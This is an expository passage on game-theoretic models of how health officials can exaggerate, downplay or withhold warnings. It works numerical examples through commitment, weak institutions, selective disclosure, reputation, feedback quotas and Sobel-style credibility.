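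A simple example, with numbers that are not the authors' own, illustrates what a government gains by exaggerating. A disease has severity 1 if mild and 5 if severe, and the probability that it is severe is 1/3. People's losses from staying at home are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and anyone who goes out expects harm equal to the severity times the share of people who are out. If people know the truth, half of them stay at home when the disease is mild and five-sixths when it is severe. The authors' formulas imply that a government that cares only about health should warn in every severe case and in half of the mild ones, as in the running example. After a warning, people expect a severity of 3 on average, and three-quarters of them stay at home.

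A false alarm thus raises the share of people who stay at home from a half to three-quarters. But because people discount all warnings, fewer stay at home when the disease really is severe. On balance, raising a false alarm in every second mild epidemic makes the average harm to health only about 2 per cent lower than under honesty.

In the model, governments exaggerate less and downplay more when the economic impact of the disease is more unequal. In the example, if the costs of staying at home ranged from 0 to 1.2 instead of 0 to 1, the best rate of false alarms would fall from 50 per cent to about 15 per cent. (The average cost also rises in this comparison, but only the spread matters in the formulas.) One explanation is that people with high costs stay at home only if they think the danger is great, so a government that wants to reach them in a severe epidemic has to keep false alarms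 rare.

ESMT Berlin's press release about the research, *When to downplay the severity of COVID-19* (2021), said these results show when governments are more likely to "misrepresent data". This overstates what the model can show, because the government in it publishes its rule and sticks to it, while a government that secretly alters its figures does neither. The press release also said that governments are transparent when they value health and the economy equally. Equal weights lie at the very edge of the transparent range, and most of that range covers governments that put the economy first. Where equality lies depends on how one converts illness and lost income into the same units.

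In *A Scalable Bayesian Persuasion Framework for Epidemic Containment on Heterogeneous Networks*, Pathak and Kulkarni (2022) changed two features of the model. People choose how much effort to put into precautions instead of choosing between staying in and going out, and each person benefits only from the efforts of their own contacts. The best policy can still be exaggeration, downplaying, full disclosure or silence, depending on how quickly the benefit of extra effort diminishes. The pattern of contacts affects how well the government does, but not which reporting rule it should choose.

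### Adding fines to messages

Governments can also fine people for breaking restrictions. *Strategic Communications with Socializing Agents under Unknown Public Health Threats*, by Xu, Chen and colleagues, models a government that commits to a schedule of both messages and fines. Fines are costly to enforce, but messages are free. Some people, called socializing agents, enjoy company so much that only heavy fines keep them at home. The rest go out if the benefit, set at 1, exceeds the fine plus the expected risk of infection.

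The best policy alternates between no fine and a fine as the disease gets more severe. When the disease is mild, the government imposes no fine and lets everyone go out. When it is moderately severe, the government imposes a fine that keeps the ordinary people at home. When it is more severe still, the government drops the fine and relies on a message. In the worst epidemics, it imposes fines heavy enough to keep everyone at home.

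The message at the third level exaggerates the danger at some severities and downplays it at others. If a quarter of the population are socializers who go out regardless, ordinary people will stay at home without a fine once they believe the severity is at least 4, because their risk is then at least 4 × 1/4 = 1. The government can send the same message for every severity between, say, 3.5 and 4.5, so that people expect 4 on average and stay at home throughout the range. They overestimate the danger in the lower half of this range and underestimate it in the upper half.

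Fines also convey information. At a severity of 2, the fine needed to keep ordinary people at home is 1/2, and at a severity of 3 it is 1/4, so anyone who knows the schedule can work out the severity from the fine. This works only if the government cannot depart from the schedule. Otherwise, when it saw a severity of 2, it would announce the fine for a severity of 3, get the same compliance and save on enforcement. People would anticipate this and stop inferring the severity from the fine. Xu and colleagues prove that a government without commitment always does strictly worse than one with it.

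They also consider a government that values economic activity. When the disease is mild enough for growth to matter more than infections, cautious people may go out less than the government would like, and fines cannot make them go out more. The government then withholds information so that people think the disease is less severe. This fits the results of de Véricourt, Gurkan and Wang, though here the government also becomes more open at somewhat higher severities, where it replaces fines with exact reports of how severe the disease is.

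### When someone can tamper with the report

The weak point in all these models is the assumption that the official will follow the rule. Under the half-of-mild-cases rule, the official must stay silent about some mild threats, even though a warning would make people take precautions. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies what happens when the rule holds only some of the time. A sender commissions a report from an institution and announces how it will be produced. With some probability, the institution is independent and produces the report as announced. Otherwise, the sender sees the truth and decides what the report will say. The audience knows this probability but cannot tell which kind of report it has received. The paper calls the probability "credibility", though "independence" describes it better.

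In the running example, suppose the institution is independent with probability 3/4. When it isn't, the official always warns. To keep the overall rate of false alarms in mild emergencies at 1/2, the official has to announce a stricter rule, with false alarms in only 1/3 of mild cases, because 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 = 1/2. People still comply with warnings, and the official's payoff stays at 2/3. If the probability of independence falls to 1/2, the announced rule must be honest, since tampering alone produces all the false alarms that people will tolerate. Below 1/2, people stop complying with warnings even if the announced rule is honest, and the official's payoff drops from 2/3 to 0.

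Lipnowski and colleagues show that such drops are common. Whenever a sender can benefit from persuasion, there is some prior belief and some level of independence at which a slight further weakening causes a sudden loss. Slightly weakening a fully independent institution rarely causes such a drop. A government that interferes with its health agency a little more each year might therefore notice no harm for some time and then lose all of the agency's influence at once. People are unlikely to agree on exactly how independent the agency is, which would probably make the loss more gradual.

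The public in the running example never benefits from weaker institutions, but other audiences can. In the authors' main example, a head of state wants a firm to invest in the country and asks the central bank to report on the economy. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. A large investment, which counts as 2, earns the firm 1 if the economy is good and loses 1 if it is bad. A small investment, which counts as 1, earns 3/4 if the economy is good and loses 1/4 if it is bad. The firm makes the large investment if it thinks the probability of a good economy is at least 3/4, the small one if it thinks the probability is at least 1/4 but below 3/4, and no investment otherwise.

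If the bank is fully independent, the leader's best report is right three times out of four. The firm makes a large investment after good news and a small one after bad news, so its investment averages 1.5. The firm's expected profit is 1/4, the same as with no report.

If the bank is independent with probability only 2/3, that report no longer works. The leader would announce good news whenever interference was possible, so the chance of a good economy after good news would be only 5/8. The leader therefore commissions a report that reveals the truth whenever the bank is independent. The firm now hears good news in every good economy and, because of interference, in a third of bad ones. After good news, it believes the chance of a good economy is exactly 3/4 and makes the large investment. After bad news, it invests nothing. Average investment falls to 4/3, but the firm's expected profit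 rises to 1/3 because the leader must provide better information to make up for the interference.

| Probability that the bank is independent | Average investment | Firm's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/2 | 1/4 |
| 2/3 | 4/3 | 1/3 |
| Just below 2/3 | 1 | 1/4 |

The firm gains because it has a middle option, which is to invest a little. A fully independent bank lets the leader use vague reports that keep the firm investing at least that much in every case. The public in the running example has only two choices, so the official has no use for such reports, and stricter rules only offset the tampering. An emergency in which people could take light precautions as well as full ones would be closer to the central bank example.

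### Hiding findings without inventing them

An official who cannot falsify results may still be able to hide them. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models a sender who publicly commits to one study but can then privately run more and publish only the convenient results. The paper gives drug companies as an example. Of 4,209 clinical trials that had to report results to the US Food and Drug Administration in 2018 and 2019, only about 41 per cent did so within the required year.

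Extra studies do not matter if the public knows how many the sender can run. The sender can then run that many, make the extra ones uninformative, and publish them all to prove that none is missing. A public register of all the studies an agency commissions might also show that none is missing.

If the public is unsure how many studies the sender can run, the outcome depends on whether the sender would still want to shift people's beliefs after carrying out its best plan. Suppose people take no precautions if they think the probability of a severe threat is below 1/3, moderate precautions between 1/3 and 2/3, and full precautions above that. If the prior is 1/3, an official who wants as much precaution as possible does best to reveal nothing, since people then always take moderate precautions. But the official would be tempted to commission a secret study and publish it only if it showed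 that the threat was severe. People who suspect this will find it slightly reassuring when no study is published, so their estimate will fall below 1/3 and they will stop taking precautions. Dai and colleagues prove that in cases like this, if people are unsure enough about how many studies the sender can run, the sender cannot do as well as with full commitment.

The official can avoid this problem when there are only two actions. People who hear a warning already take all the precautions the official wants, and people who hear none know the threat is mild, so no further study could help. Dai and colleagues make the same point about Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor.

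Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, drop even the public first study. Their sender privately runs as many studies as circumstances allow and shows the audience whichever results suit its purpose. The audience knows this and discounts the results accordingly. Suppose the official in the running example can run either one or two studies, with equal probability. Each study always detects a severe threat and gives a false positive for a mild one 38 per cent of the time. The official publishes a positive result if there is one. The chance of at least one false positive is 38 per cent with one study and 62 per cent with two. These average to the same 50 per cent as before, so the official again gets 2/3.

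Arieli and Stewart find that a sender can match the full-commitment payoff under fairly general conditions. This seems to conflict with Dai and colleagues, but the two papers make different assumptions about how people react to unexpected evidence. Arieli and Stewart's main result allows people to disbelieve an unexpected study even if it proves that the threat is severe, which Dai and colleagues do not allow. The two approaches give the same result for the running example.

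In both papers the audience can check whatever the sender discloses. The public can check published laboratory results in this way, but it has only the official's word that masks are "not effective". An official making that kind of statement needs another reason to follow the rule, such as wanting to be believed in the next emergency.

### Does an expected exaggeration deceive anyone?

The official's false alarms are still deceptive by Sobel's definition. But people who know the rule understand what a warning means, since they expect half of all warnings to be false.

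Martínez argues in *Deception as cooperation* that calling such signals manipulative can be a mistake. He treats the sender and receiver as jointly building a code that turns facts into actions, although they want somewhat different things from it. He thinks we should judge the code as a whole rather than its individual signals.

Martínez's main example, which comes from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, has three equally likely states. In each of the first two, the receiver has an ideal action that is worth 10 to the receiver but only 2 to the sender. A third action gives the receiver 8 and the sender 10 in either of those states. In the last state, the same action is best for both sides, and each gets 10. The sender therefore prefers to use the same signal for the first two states. Skyrms counts that signal as deceptive because it makes a false state seem more likely and the sender benefits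 from the confusion.

Martínez accepts Skyrms's definition but denies that a signal that meets it is necessarily manipulative. With a separate signal for each state, the sender averages about 4.7 and the receiver 10. With the shared signal, the sender averages 10 and the receiver about 8.7. A compromise halfway between the two divides the benefits evenly but can still contain signals that Skyrms would call deceptive. Martínez adds that receivers also have power, because they can refuse to take the actions the sender wants. He acknowledges that the compromises are not equilibria.

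The official's best rule in the running example is much harder to describe as cooperation, because the public gains nothing from listening. Skyrms's receiver gains from listening even under the code the sender likes best, since the receiver would average only about 6.7 without any signals. False alarms in a quarter of mild emergencies come closer to what Martínez has in mind, because both sides then do better than if the official said nothing.

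The software developer and blogger Zack Davis applied the argument to masks in *Comment on 'Deception as Cooperation'*, imagining a health agency that advises people against buying masks in order to save them for doctors. The advice looks dishonest if its purpose is to tell people how to avoid disease. If it is seen only as a channel connecting states of the world to people's actions, however, the agency is using the channel well. An earlier post by Davis, *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, asked whether someone who says "dog" while pointing to a dog four times out of five and to a tree the fifth time is lying a fifth of the time, or using the word to mean "probably a dog". Davis accepts that a signal may not be a lie in any absolute sense, but still distinguishes between maps drawn to show people what matters for their decisions and maps drawn to control those decisions.

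In the comments, one reader objected to Davis that the agency loses credibility and so has less influence the next time it sends a signal. Another pointed out that most speakers use words in the ordinary way, and that the few who use them to steer people depend on the trust the others have earned. *Deception as Mimicry*, a later philosophical paper, similarly treats deception as mimicry. Saying that masks were "not effective" could discourage people from buying them only because people took the words in the sense doctors normally use.

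Whether the first reader is right depends on whether people know the rule. An agency that openly warns in half of all mild emergencies does not lose influence when a warning turns out to be false, because people already expected false warnings at that rate. Davis's agency never announced a rule, so people who discover that it slanted its advice to protect supplies learn something new about how it speaks and have good reason to trust its next announcement less.

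## Credibility as the value of being believed next time

An official who expects more emergencies has a reason to remain believable, even when nobody can hold the official to a published rule. A false warning that works today may lead people to ignore a true one later. Economists have long applied this reasoning to central banks. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, found that a policymaker's concern for reputation can partly replace a formal rule, though less well when the policymaker gives the future little weight.

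### What an exposed lie costs

Suppose the official in the running example faces a long series of emergencies, each severe with probability 1/3. People trust the official at first, but if they ever discover that a warning was false, they ignore every later one. They can carry out this threat because it means switching to babbling, which is always an equilibrium.

Three quantities decide whether the official tells the truth about a mild threat:

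- S is the size of today's stake, meaning what the official gains if people take precautions now. In an ordinary emergency it is 1.
- q is the chance of exposure, meaning the probability that people find out that a false warning was false.
- d is the discount factor, the weight the official gives to the next emergency relative to this one.

An honest official whom people trust averages 1/3 per emergency, and one whom nobody believes gets 0. Credibility is therefore worth 1/3 in every future emergency, and its total value today is

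d × 1/3 + d² × 1/3 + d³ × 1/3 + … = d / (3(1 − d))

A false warning gains the official S now and loses this total with probability q. Honesty pays if

S ≤ q × d / (3(1 − d))

If the stake is ordinary (S = 1) and exposure is certain (q = 1), the official stays honest as long as d is at least 3/4. If d is 0.95 and exposure is still certain, the official is tempted only when today's stake is more than about 6.3 times the ordinary one. If people discover only half of all false warnings, that limit falls to about 3.2. The figures in this section illustrate the model and are not estimates for any real agency.

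Unlike an official who speaks only once, a patient official who will speak again can be both completely honest and completely trusted. But patience does not guarantee this, because an official whom people ignore from the start has no credibility to protect.

Credibility is also worth more to an official who has serious emergencies to report more often. If only one emergency in ten were severe, a trusted official would gain 1/10 per emergency instead of 1/3, and honesty in the ordinary case would require a d of about 0.91 instead of 0.75. An agency that deals mostly with minor threats has more opportunities to give false warnings, and it gives fewer true warnings that depend on its being believed.

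A deception can come to light without an investigator, as when Fauci explained to a reporter how he had chosen his herd-immunity figures. False reassurance is also easier to detect than exaggeration. If an official calls a severe threat mild and people carry on as usual, the damage will probably reveal the truth. If people take precautions against an exaggerated threat, the official can say that the precautions worked. The fear of losing credibility therefore deters exaggeration less than false reassurance.

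### Rare emergencies and short careers

The discount factor, d, covers the whole period between one emergency and the next. If the official values a payoff next year at 97 per cent of the same payoff this year, and emergencies come every n years, then d is 0.97ⁿ.

| Years between emergencies | Discount factor d | Largest stake at which honesty pays (exposure certain) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 10.8 |
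| 5 | 0.86 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 0.76 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

With an ordinary stake of 1 and all else equal, the official stays honest if emergencies come every nine years but not if they come every ten, because the next chance to be believed is then slightly too far away to make honesty worthwhile.

A yearly weight of 0.97 applies to an official who expects to still be in the job at the next emergency and to care about it. If the official instead has a one-in-five chance of leaving each year and does not care what happens to the agency afterwards, the yearly weight falls to 0.97 × 0.8, or about 0.78. Honesty then holds if emergencies come every year but fails if they come every two years, because d is then only 0.60. Career staff who will inherit the agency's reputation have more reason to object to a lie than a director who is about to retire.

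Routine announcements can give an agency a reason to stay honest even though disasters are rare. A health agency also issues advice about influenza, heatwaves and contaminated food, and a lie about a pandemic may lead people to ignore all of it. If the agency has one such occasion a year, each worth 1, the table's first row applies and it will not lie for a stake of up to 10.8. But the stake in a pandemic may be fifty times what it is in a heatwave, and then the routine advice will not be enough to keep the agency honest. Routine advice also helps only if people treat the agency as one speaker. If they attribute the lie to a particular director or crisis, they may go on trusting the agency's advice about heatwaves, which removes part of the penalty for lying.

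### Stakes the public can see

Suppose that the official's stake is 20 in one emergency in ten and 1 in the rest. The public's payoffs are the same in both kinds of emergency. Let d be 0.95, and suppose that the public discovers every false warning.

The stake now averages 2.9. If people believed the official in every emergency, credibility would be worth 2.9/3 per emergency, or about 18.4 in total. That is less than 20, so the official would lie when the stake was large and the threat mild. If people can see that the stake is large, they will expect this and ignore the warning even when the threat is severe, because they can't tell a true warning from a false one. The official therefore loses the public's response in the emergencies where he or she most wants it. Credibility survives in the other nine emergencies out of ten and is still worth 5.7, easily enough to deter a lie that would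 gain 1.

The logic comes from the study of cartels. Rotemberg and Saloner (1984), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, considered firms that keep prices high by tacit agreement, each knowing that if it undercuts the others, they will all compete fiercely from then on. In a boom, a firm gains more by undercutting, but the later punishment stays the same. If the firms can choose only between the cartel price and the competitive price, they all expect cooperation to fail in a large enough boom. That expectation makes it fail, and no firm is punished because none was relying on the others.

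Rotemberg and Saloner also show that firms free to set any price can keep part of the benefit of cooperating in a boom by lowering the price just enough to make undercutting unattractive. The equivalent in an emergency would be a weaker public response to warnings. If only three people in four acted on warnings when the stake was large, a false warning would gain the official 15 instead of 20. Credibility would be worth 15.2, so the official would be honest again. But the remaining quarter would have to ignore a warning they had every reason to believe, even though each of them would be safer heeding it.

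### Stakes the public cannot see

Now suppose that only the official knows when the stake is large, perhaps because no one else knows how few hospital beds are free. People who hear a warning cannot tell whether it comes from an ordinary emergency, in which the official is honest, or from one with a large stake, in which the official is willing to lie.

In thirty typical emergencies, ten threats are severe and twenty are mild, and the official has a large stake in two of the mild ones. The official warns the public in those two and in all ten severe ones. The probability that a threat is severe after a warning is therefore 5/6, so people take precautions. They know that the official sometimes lies, and roughly how often and why, but they can't tell which warnings are false. The lies work for the same reason that rare false alarms work under a published rule, and they have the same limit.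 If the official had an irresistible stake in more than half of all mild emergencies, people would stop acting on warnings.

Unlike false alarms under a published rule, these lies are punished, because the first one exposed ends all trust. The official lies in one emergency out of fifteen on average. If the same lies had no consequences, the official's future warnings would be worth 43.7. The risk of losing all trust reduces the value of credibility to 19.3, which is still enough to keep the official honest when the stake is 1 but not when it is 20. Honesty in every emergency would be worth 18.4 if people could count on it, so the punishment cancels nearly all of what the official gains by lying.

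Until the first exposed lie, the public acts correctly in fourteen out of fifteen emergencies. After it, people always carry on as usual, which is right in two out of three. Models of cartels show the same contrast. Rotemberg and Saloner point out that their firms never punish each other, because everybody can observe demand, whereas firms in an earlier model by Edward Green and Robert Porter alternate between cooperation and price wars.

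### Would people really stop listening?

Permanent distrust is a harsh penalty, and it also harms the people who impose it. A milder penalty would often be enough to deter lying. If d is 0.95, the stake is ordinary and a lie is certain to be exposed, the official stays honest as long as people would respond to a lie by ignoring warnings in the next four emergencies and then listening again.

Both sides would like to skip even a short penalty. After a lie comes out, the official can apologise and propose returning to honest talk at once, and the public would gain by agreeing. But if the official can count on forgiveness, the threat of a penalty does not deter lying. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, study how much honesty is possible despite this problem. Their main example is a minister who depends on a long-serving civil servant, as in the television comedy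 *Yes Minister*. They rule out any arrangement in which both sides would at some point rather switch to another part of it, such as returning to the honest phase instead of carrying out the punishment.

Kivinen and Kuzmics prove that the listener can then never get close to the payoff from full honesty and full use of the information. One of their examples uses the same numbers as here, with two in three threats being mild. If the arrangement is also efficient, meaning that no other outcome would benefit both sides, the listener's average payoff must stay below 5/6, compared with 1 under perfect honesty. The listener can get nearly 5/6 if the official always tells the truth and the listener takes precautions anyway in about a quarter of mild emergencies, as the official would like. This raises the official's payoff from 1/3 to about 1/2. False alarms in a quarter of mild emergencies would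 produce the same payoffs, and Kivinen and Kuzmics note that the two sides could reach the same compromise through slightly distorted reports that the listener pretends to believe.

The concession lets the listener punish a lie without being hurt by the punishment. After a lie, the official has to go back to telling the truth, while the listener acts on only about half of the warnings. The listener still gets about 5/6, no less than before, so has no reason to end the punishment. The official can get at most about 1/2 during this phase, even by lying, so gains nothing by provoking it.

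A minister can strike such a bargain with a civil servant more easily than a population of millions can. Each citizen who hears that a threat is mild would do better to carry on as usual, regardless of how that affected the official's later incentives. The public can't negotiate as a body, but it can forgive, and a government that replaces the head of a discredited agency is in effect asking for forgiveness. If people forgive too readily, an official has less to lose than the honesty condition implies.

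### Why patience does not permit lying half the time

An official who could commit to a rule of warning in half of all mild emergencies would get an average payoff of 2/3, which is more than honesty would yield. In *Persuasion for the Long Run*, Best and Quigley (2017) asked whether a patient sender could get as much through reputation alone. The sender in their model meets a new receiver each time, who knows the record but cares only about the present decision.

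Their theorem shows that, apart from coincidental cases, the sender can match the commitment payoff only if people always learn the truth afterwards and the best rule involves no random lying, so that the sender gives the same message every time the same state occurs. If both conditions hold, a patient enough sender can match that payoff.

The half-of-mild-cases rule fails the second condition. The official will warn in some mild emergencies and stay silent in identical ones only if indifferent between the two. A warning gains the official 1 immediately, so it has to bring a later loss worth exactly 1. If the loss were smaller, the official would warn every time and people would stop believing the warnings. Mild emergencies therefore add nothing to the official's payoff once the punishment is counted, and the official's average payoff is 1/3, the same as under honesty. The public is worse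 off because half of the warnings are false. Greater patience doesn't help, because the loss has to match the gain however much the official values the future.

Pei (2020), in *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost*, attributes the problem to what people can observe. They can see that a warning was false, but not whether the official was keeping to the agreed rate of false warnings, so they have to punish lies that the rule allowed. Pei also shows that a patient sender can recover the commitment payoff, or come close to it, when listeners are unsure how much the sender dislikes lying.

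The theorem still leaves room for exaggeration, because a rule can exaggerate without being random. The flood agency that sets its alarm at a low river level, for instance, always gives the same message at the same level. If people can check the level afterwards, a patient agency can keep to this rule without being punished. But if it gives different messages at the same level, it cannot expect people to take its word that it planned to.

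Best and Quigley describe a device that lets people check whether an official is following a rule for lying at random. The official shakes a coin in a cup, looks at it, and leaves it covered on the table. In a mild emergency, the official warns if the coin shows heads and stays silent if it shows tails. Afterwards people lift the cup, and a false warning counts as a violation only if the coin shows tails. When people always learn the truth, an official who follows the rule is never punished and gets the full 2/3. A time-locked safe or a blockchain record could serve the same purpose. It is hard to imagine a health minister using such a record to justify a false alarm, but an official would need this kind of evidence to lie half the time and keep people's trust.

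### When the feedback is sometimes wrong

The other condition in the theorem matters even for an official who never wants to lie. Best and Quigley illustrate it with an online seller whose goods are high quality one time in three. Customers buy if they think the chance of high quality is at least 1/2, and they leave reviews that are correct with probability p. The running example has the same numbers, with an official in place of the seller, a severe threat in place of high quality, and precautions in place of a purchase. The review corresponds to whatever people later conclude about the threat.

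Suppose people respond to an apparently false warning with a spell of disbelief that costs the official 1/p. In a mild emergency, a false warning gains 1 and leads to this penalty with probability p, for an expected cost of 1. The official gains nothing by lying. In a severe emergency, the official gives a true warning and gains 1, but with probability 1 − p people wrongly conclude that it was false. The expected cost of such accidents is (1 − p)/p. Since one emergency in three is severe, the official's average payoff is

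1/3 × (1 − (1 − p)/p) = (2p − 1)/(3p)

| Probability that later feedback is right | Honest official's average payoff |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.22 |
| 0.6 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0 |

The official in this table never lies, and people know this. They still have to disbelieve the official for a while after a true warning that looks false, because an official who could explain such warnings away would soon start giving false ones. The public loses as much as the official does, since it also goes without information during these periods. The losses from maintaining credibility this way could be large for an agency whose successful warnings look like false alarms because people took precautions and nothing happened.

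### Publishing less of the record

Best and Quigley found that a cruder record of an official's past can make honesty easier to enforce than a complete one can, because of what each listener can infer about the present warning.

In one scheme, an independent body reviews the sender's record after a long series of announcements and publishes only a good or bad rating. For example, a weather office might report on 120 storms between reviews, about forty of them severe, and the reviewer allows it slightly fewer than forty false alarms. The office keeps its good rating for the next 120 storms if it stays within that limit; otherwise, it gets a bad rating for a fixed period, during which nobody listens to it. Residents see the current rating but not the tally, and they do not know when the next review is due.

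Chance errors largely cancel out over so many storms, so an office that follows the rule nearly always passes and is rarely punished. Its average payoff is therefore close to the 2/3 it could get with commitment. Residents who hear a warning know that slightly more than half of all warnings are true, so they take precautions.

This would not work if residents could see the full tally. Suppose the office had used only thirty of its allowed false alarms with five storms to go. It could warn about all five without any risk of failing the review, and residents who knew this would ignore it. The office could then persuade them only if each false warning carried its own penalty, which would bring back the harmful punishments. Residents who see only the rating cannot tell when the office is in this position, so they judge each warning by how reliable warnings are on average.

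The final version, published in the Journal of Political Economy as *Persuasion for the long run*, states more broadly that suitable summary statistics can support, without costly punishment, any pattern of communication that the sender prefers to the one-off outcome.

The scheme's value to the public depends on where the reviewer sets the limit. If later feedback is right nine times in ten, a reviewer who lets events seem to contradict just over 10 per cent of warnings gets nearly complete honesty. Both sides then do better than with a full record, because they avoid the accidental punishments. A reviewer who allows just under 50 per cent lets the office exaggerate almost as much as it likes, and residents end up hardly better off than if they had ignored its warnings. The scheme also needs a long run of announcements. A weather service makes enough of them, but pandemics are too rare for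 the scheme to work.

Best and Quigley find some support in a reform of American financial advice. Stockbrokers had a reason to recommend buying, and before 2002 about 60 per cent of their recommendations were to buy. That year the industry's self-regulating body required firms to publish the overall distribution of their recommendations. The share of "buy" recommendations dropped almost immediately to 51 per cent, and to 42 per cent by the following year. Share prices also began to respond more strongly to "buy" recommendations, which suggests investors found them more convincing. However, share prices had been falling for two years, which may have made brokers more cautious anyway. The reform also differed from the rating scheme in that it told investors how often a firm said "buy" but not how often it had been right.

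### Rationing warnings when the truth never comes out

If people never learn whether past warnings were true, q is 0 and the honesty condition fails for any stake. But they can still count the warnings, and Jain (2026) showed in *Dynamic Cheap Talk Without Feedback* that counting can be enough, even if the speaker never finds out how the listener responded.

In Jain's construction, the listener divides time into long blocks and gives each message a quota. In the running example, a block might contain 1,200 emergencies, with a quota of 800 warnings. The public acts on warnings until the official has used all 800, then treats any further warning as if the official had said "mild". If the official ever has as many warnings left as there are emergencies left in the block, the public takes precautions in all of those emergencies, whatever the official says. As a result, the public takes precautions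 exactly 800 times in each block.

The official in the running example wants precautions equally in every emergency, and the quota fixes how many times people take them, so the official no longer gains anything by shifting a warning from a severe threat to a mild one. The official is therefore willing to warn about all of the roughly 400 severe threats and use the other 400 warnings on mild ones. The average payoff is 2/3, the same as with full commitment. Jain proves that this holds generally for speakers whose payoff depends only on what the listener does. An earlier draft by Jain compares the quota to a university rule requiring a professor to give an A to exactly a tenth of the students.

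By the same reasoning, the public could set a stricter quota. If it allowed 400 warnings per block, the official would be willing to use nearly all of them on severe threats, and the public would learn almost everything it wanted to know.

Willingness is a weak motive, though. An official who cares slightly about the public's welfare will put the warnings where they do the most good, but one who cares slightly more about mild threats in marginal constituencies will use the warnings for those instead. Best and Quigley also note that an impatient sender facing a simple quota would use it all up on the first receivers, regardless of the truth, and that receivers who expected this would ignore the messages. Jain avoids this problem by considering speakers patient enough that they gain almost nothing from using the quota early.

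Near the end of a block, once the quota has run out, the construction also requires people to ignore warnings that they may have good reason to believe. Jain accepts this because it happens in only a tiny share of periods when blocks are long, so nobody could gain more than a very small amount by breaking the rules. In earlier work, Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos required listeners to do what is best for them after every possible history and reached the opposite conclusion, that repetition without feedback does not help speakers of this kind at all.

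For emergencies, the stricter standard seems the better guide. Few people would ignore a believable warning of a deadly threat because the agency had already used its quota for the block. When blocks are short, severe threats often outnumber the warnings allowed. With twelve emergencies and a quota of four warnings, there is a 37 per cent chance that five or more of the threats will be severe, which would leave the official with no warning for at least one of them.

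## When the public does not know whether the official is honest

In the repeated games described so far, people know exactly what the official wants, and honesty lasts only while the expected loss of credibility outweighs today's gain from lying. Real audiences are often unsure whether the person speaking would lie at all. Economists model this doubt by supposing that there are different types of official. An honest official always reports the truth, while an opportunistic one does so only when it pays. Officials know their own type, but the public knows only how likely each type is. An official's reputation is the probability that people give to the honest type. (People may also doubt an official's competence, which is a separate problem.)

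### What a true warning proves

People who later learn whether a message was true can use Bayes' rule to revise the official's reputation, just as they revise their beliefs about the threat. Suppose that an opportunist would fear panic and admit to a severe threat only one time in four, and that the official's reputation starts at 1/2. The official warns of a severe threat, and the threat turns out to be severe. An honest official would certainly have given this warning, so the official's reputation rises to

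(1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/4) = 4/5

If the official had called the threat mild, their reputation would have dropped to 0 once the truth came out, because an honest official never calls a serious threat mild.

If an opportunist would always want people to take precautions, as in the running example, the same true warning leaves the reputation at 1/2, because both types would warn of a severe threat. An official suspected of exaggerating gains trust by admitting that a threat is mild. If an opportunist would admit this half the time, one confirmed admission raises the reputation from 1/2 to 2/3.

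Doubt about the official's type also changes the outcome when the official speaks only once. An opportunist then has nothing to lose and warns in every emergency. People know this, but they also know the official may be honest. If the official's reputation is at least 1/2, they expect false alarms in at most half of mild emergencies, so they still act on warnings, including false ones.

### Earning trust in order to spend it

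An opportunist who expects to speak again can build this kind of trust deliberately. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) modelled a listener who does not know whether the speaker is a friend, who tells the truth, or an enemy, who wants the listener to make mistakes. The enemy gains credibility by providing accurate and valuable information, then lies when enough is at stake relative to the future value of that trust. Once the listener discovers the lie, they know the speaker is an enemy and stop believing anything the speaker says.

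Ettinger and Jehiel (2020) give a wartime example in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*. German intelligence gained control of the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network, and kept sending messages to Moscow. Some of the messages were accurate and important, presumably so that Moscow would believe a false one at a decisive moment.

Ettinger and Jehiel solved a version of Sobel's game with twenty rounds, in which the fifth round counts five times as much as any other. One sender in five is a friend. In equilibrium, an enemy who has not yet lied does so with probability 0.48 in the first round, 0.46 in the second, 0.39 in the third and 0.20 in the fourth, and always lies in the fifth. Only about 14 per cent of enemies wait until then. If they all waited, listeners would trust early messages completely, and an enemy could do better by lying at once. Listeners also could not use a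 clean record to tell friends from enemies in the fifth round, because both would have one.

Four true messages raise the probability that the sender is a friend from 20 to 65 per cent. Even so, a rational listener becomes much more cautious in the fifth round, because the chance that the next message is a lie, given a clean record, rises from 8 per cent in the fourth round to 35 per cent in the fifth. If the fifth round counts ten times as much as the others, the chance of a lie in that round is 42 per cent.

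An agency's record in small emergencies is therefore weaker evidence of its honesty in a very large one, because an opportunist has good reason to be accurate about heatwaves to be believed about a pandemic. A record is more convincing if it includes times when the agency told the truth despite a strong temptation to lie. Sobel's enemy is an extreme case, however, because the enemy wants the listener to be wrong whatever the facts. This may describe an official covering up their own negligence, but an official who merely wants more precautions has no reason to lie about a severe threat.

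In practice, people may not be cautious enough when the stakes rise. Ettinger and Jehiel had 417 people, mostly students in Paris, play the game. In the standard version, 28 per cent of human senders told the truth for four rounds and lied in the crucial fifth, twice the predicted share. They averaged 361 points over the five rounds, against 292 for senders who lied earlier. Of the receivers who had seen no lie by the fifth round, 57 per cent trusted each new message at least as much as the last, including the fifth. Only 24 per cent grew more trusting over the first four rounds and then more careful in the fifth.

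Most receivers knew that human senders lied half the time on average but did not know that the senders gained from their mistakes. Telling them this made little difference the first two times they played, though they learned with more practice. Ettinger and Jehiel think that many receivers expected liars to lie at the same rate in every round, so each true message made them more confident that they had met a friend.

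### Why a well-meaning adviser might hold back a warning

Sobel assumes that the friend always tells the truth. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, showed that an adviser who wants exactly what the listener wants may still lie to avoid looking biased. In this model, advisers have imperfect information, and a biased adviser always wants the listener to do more.

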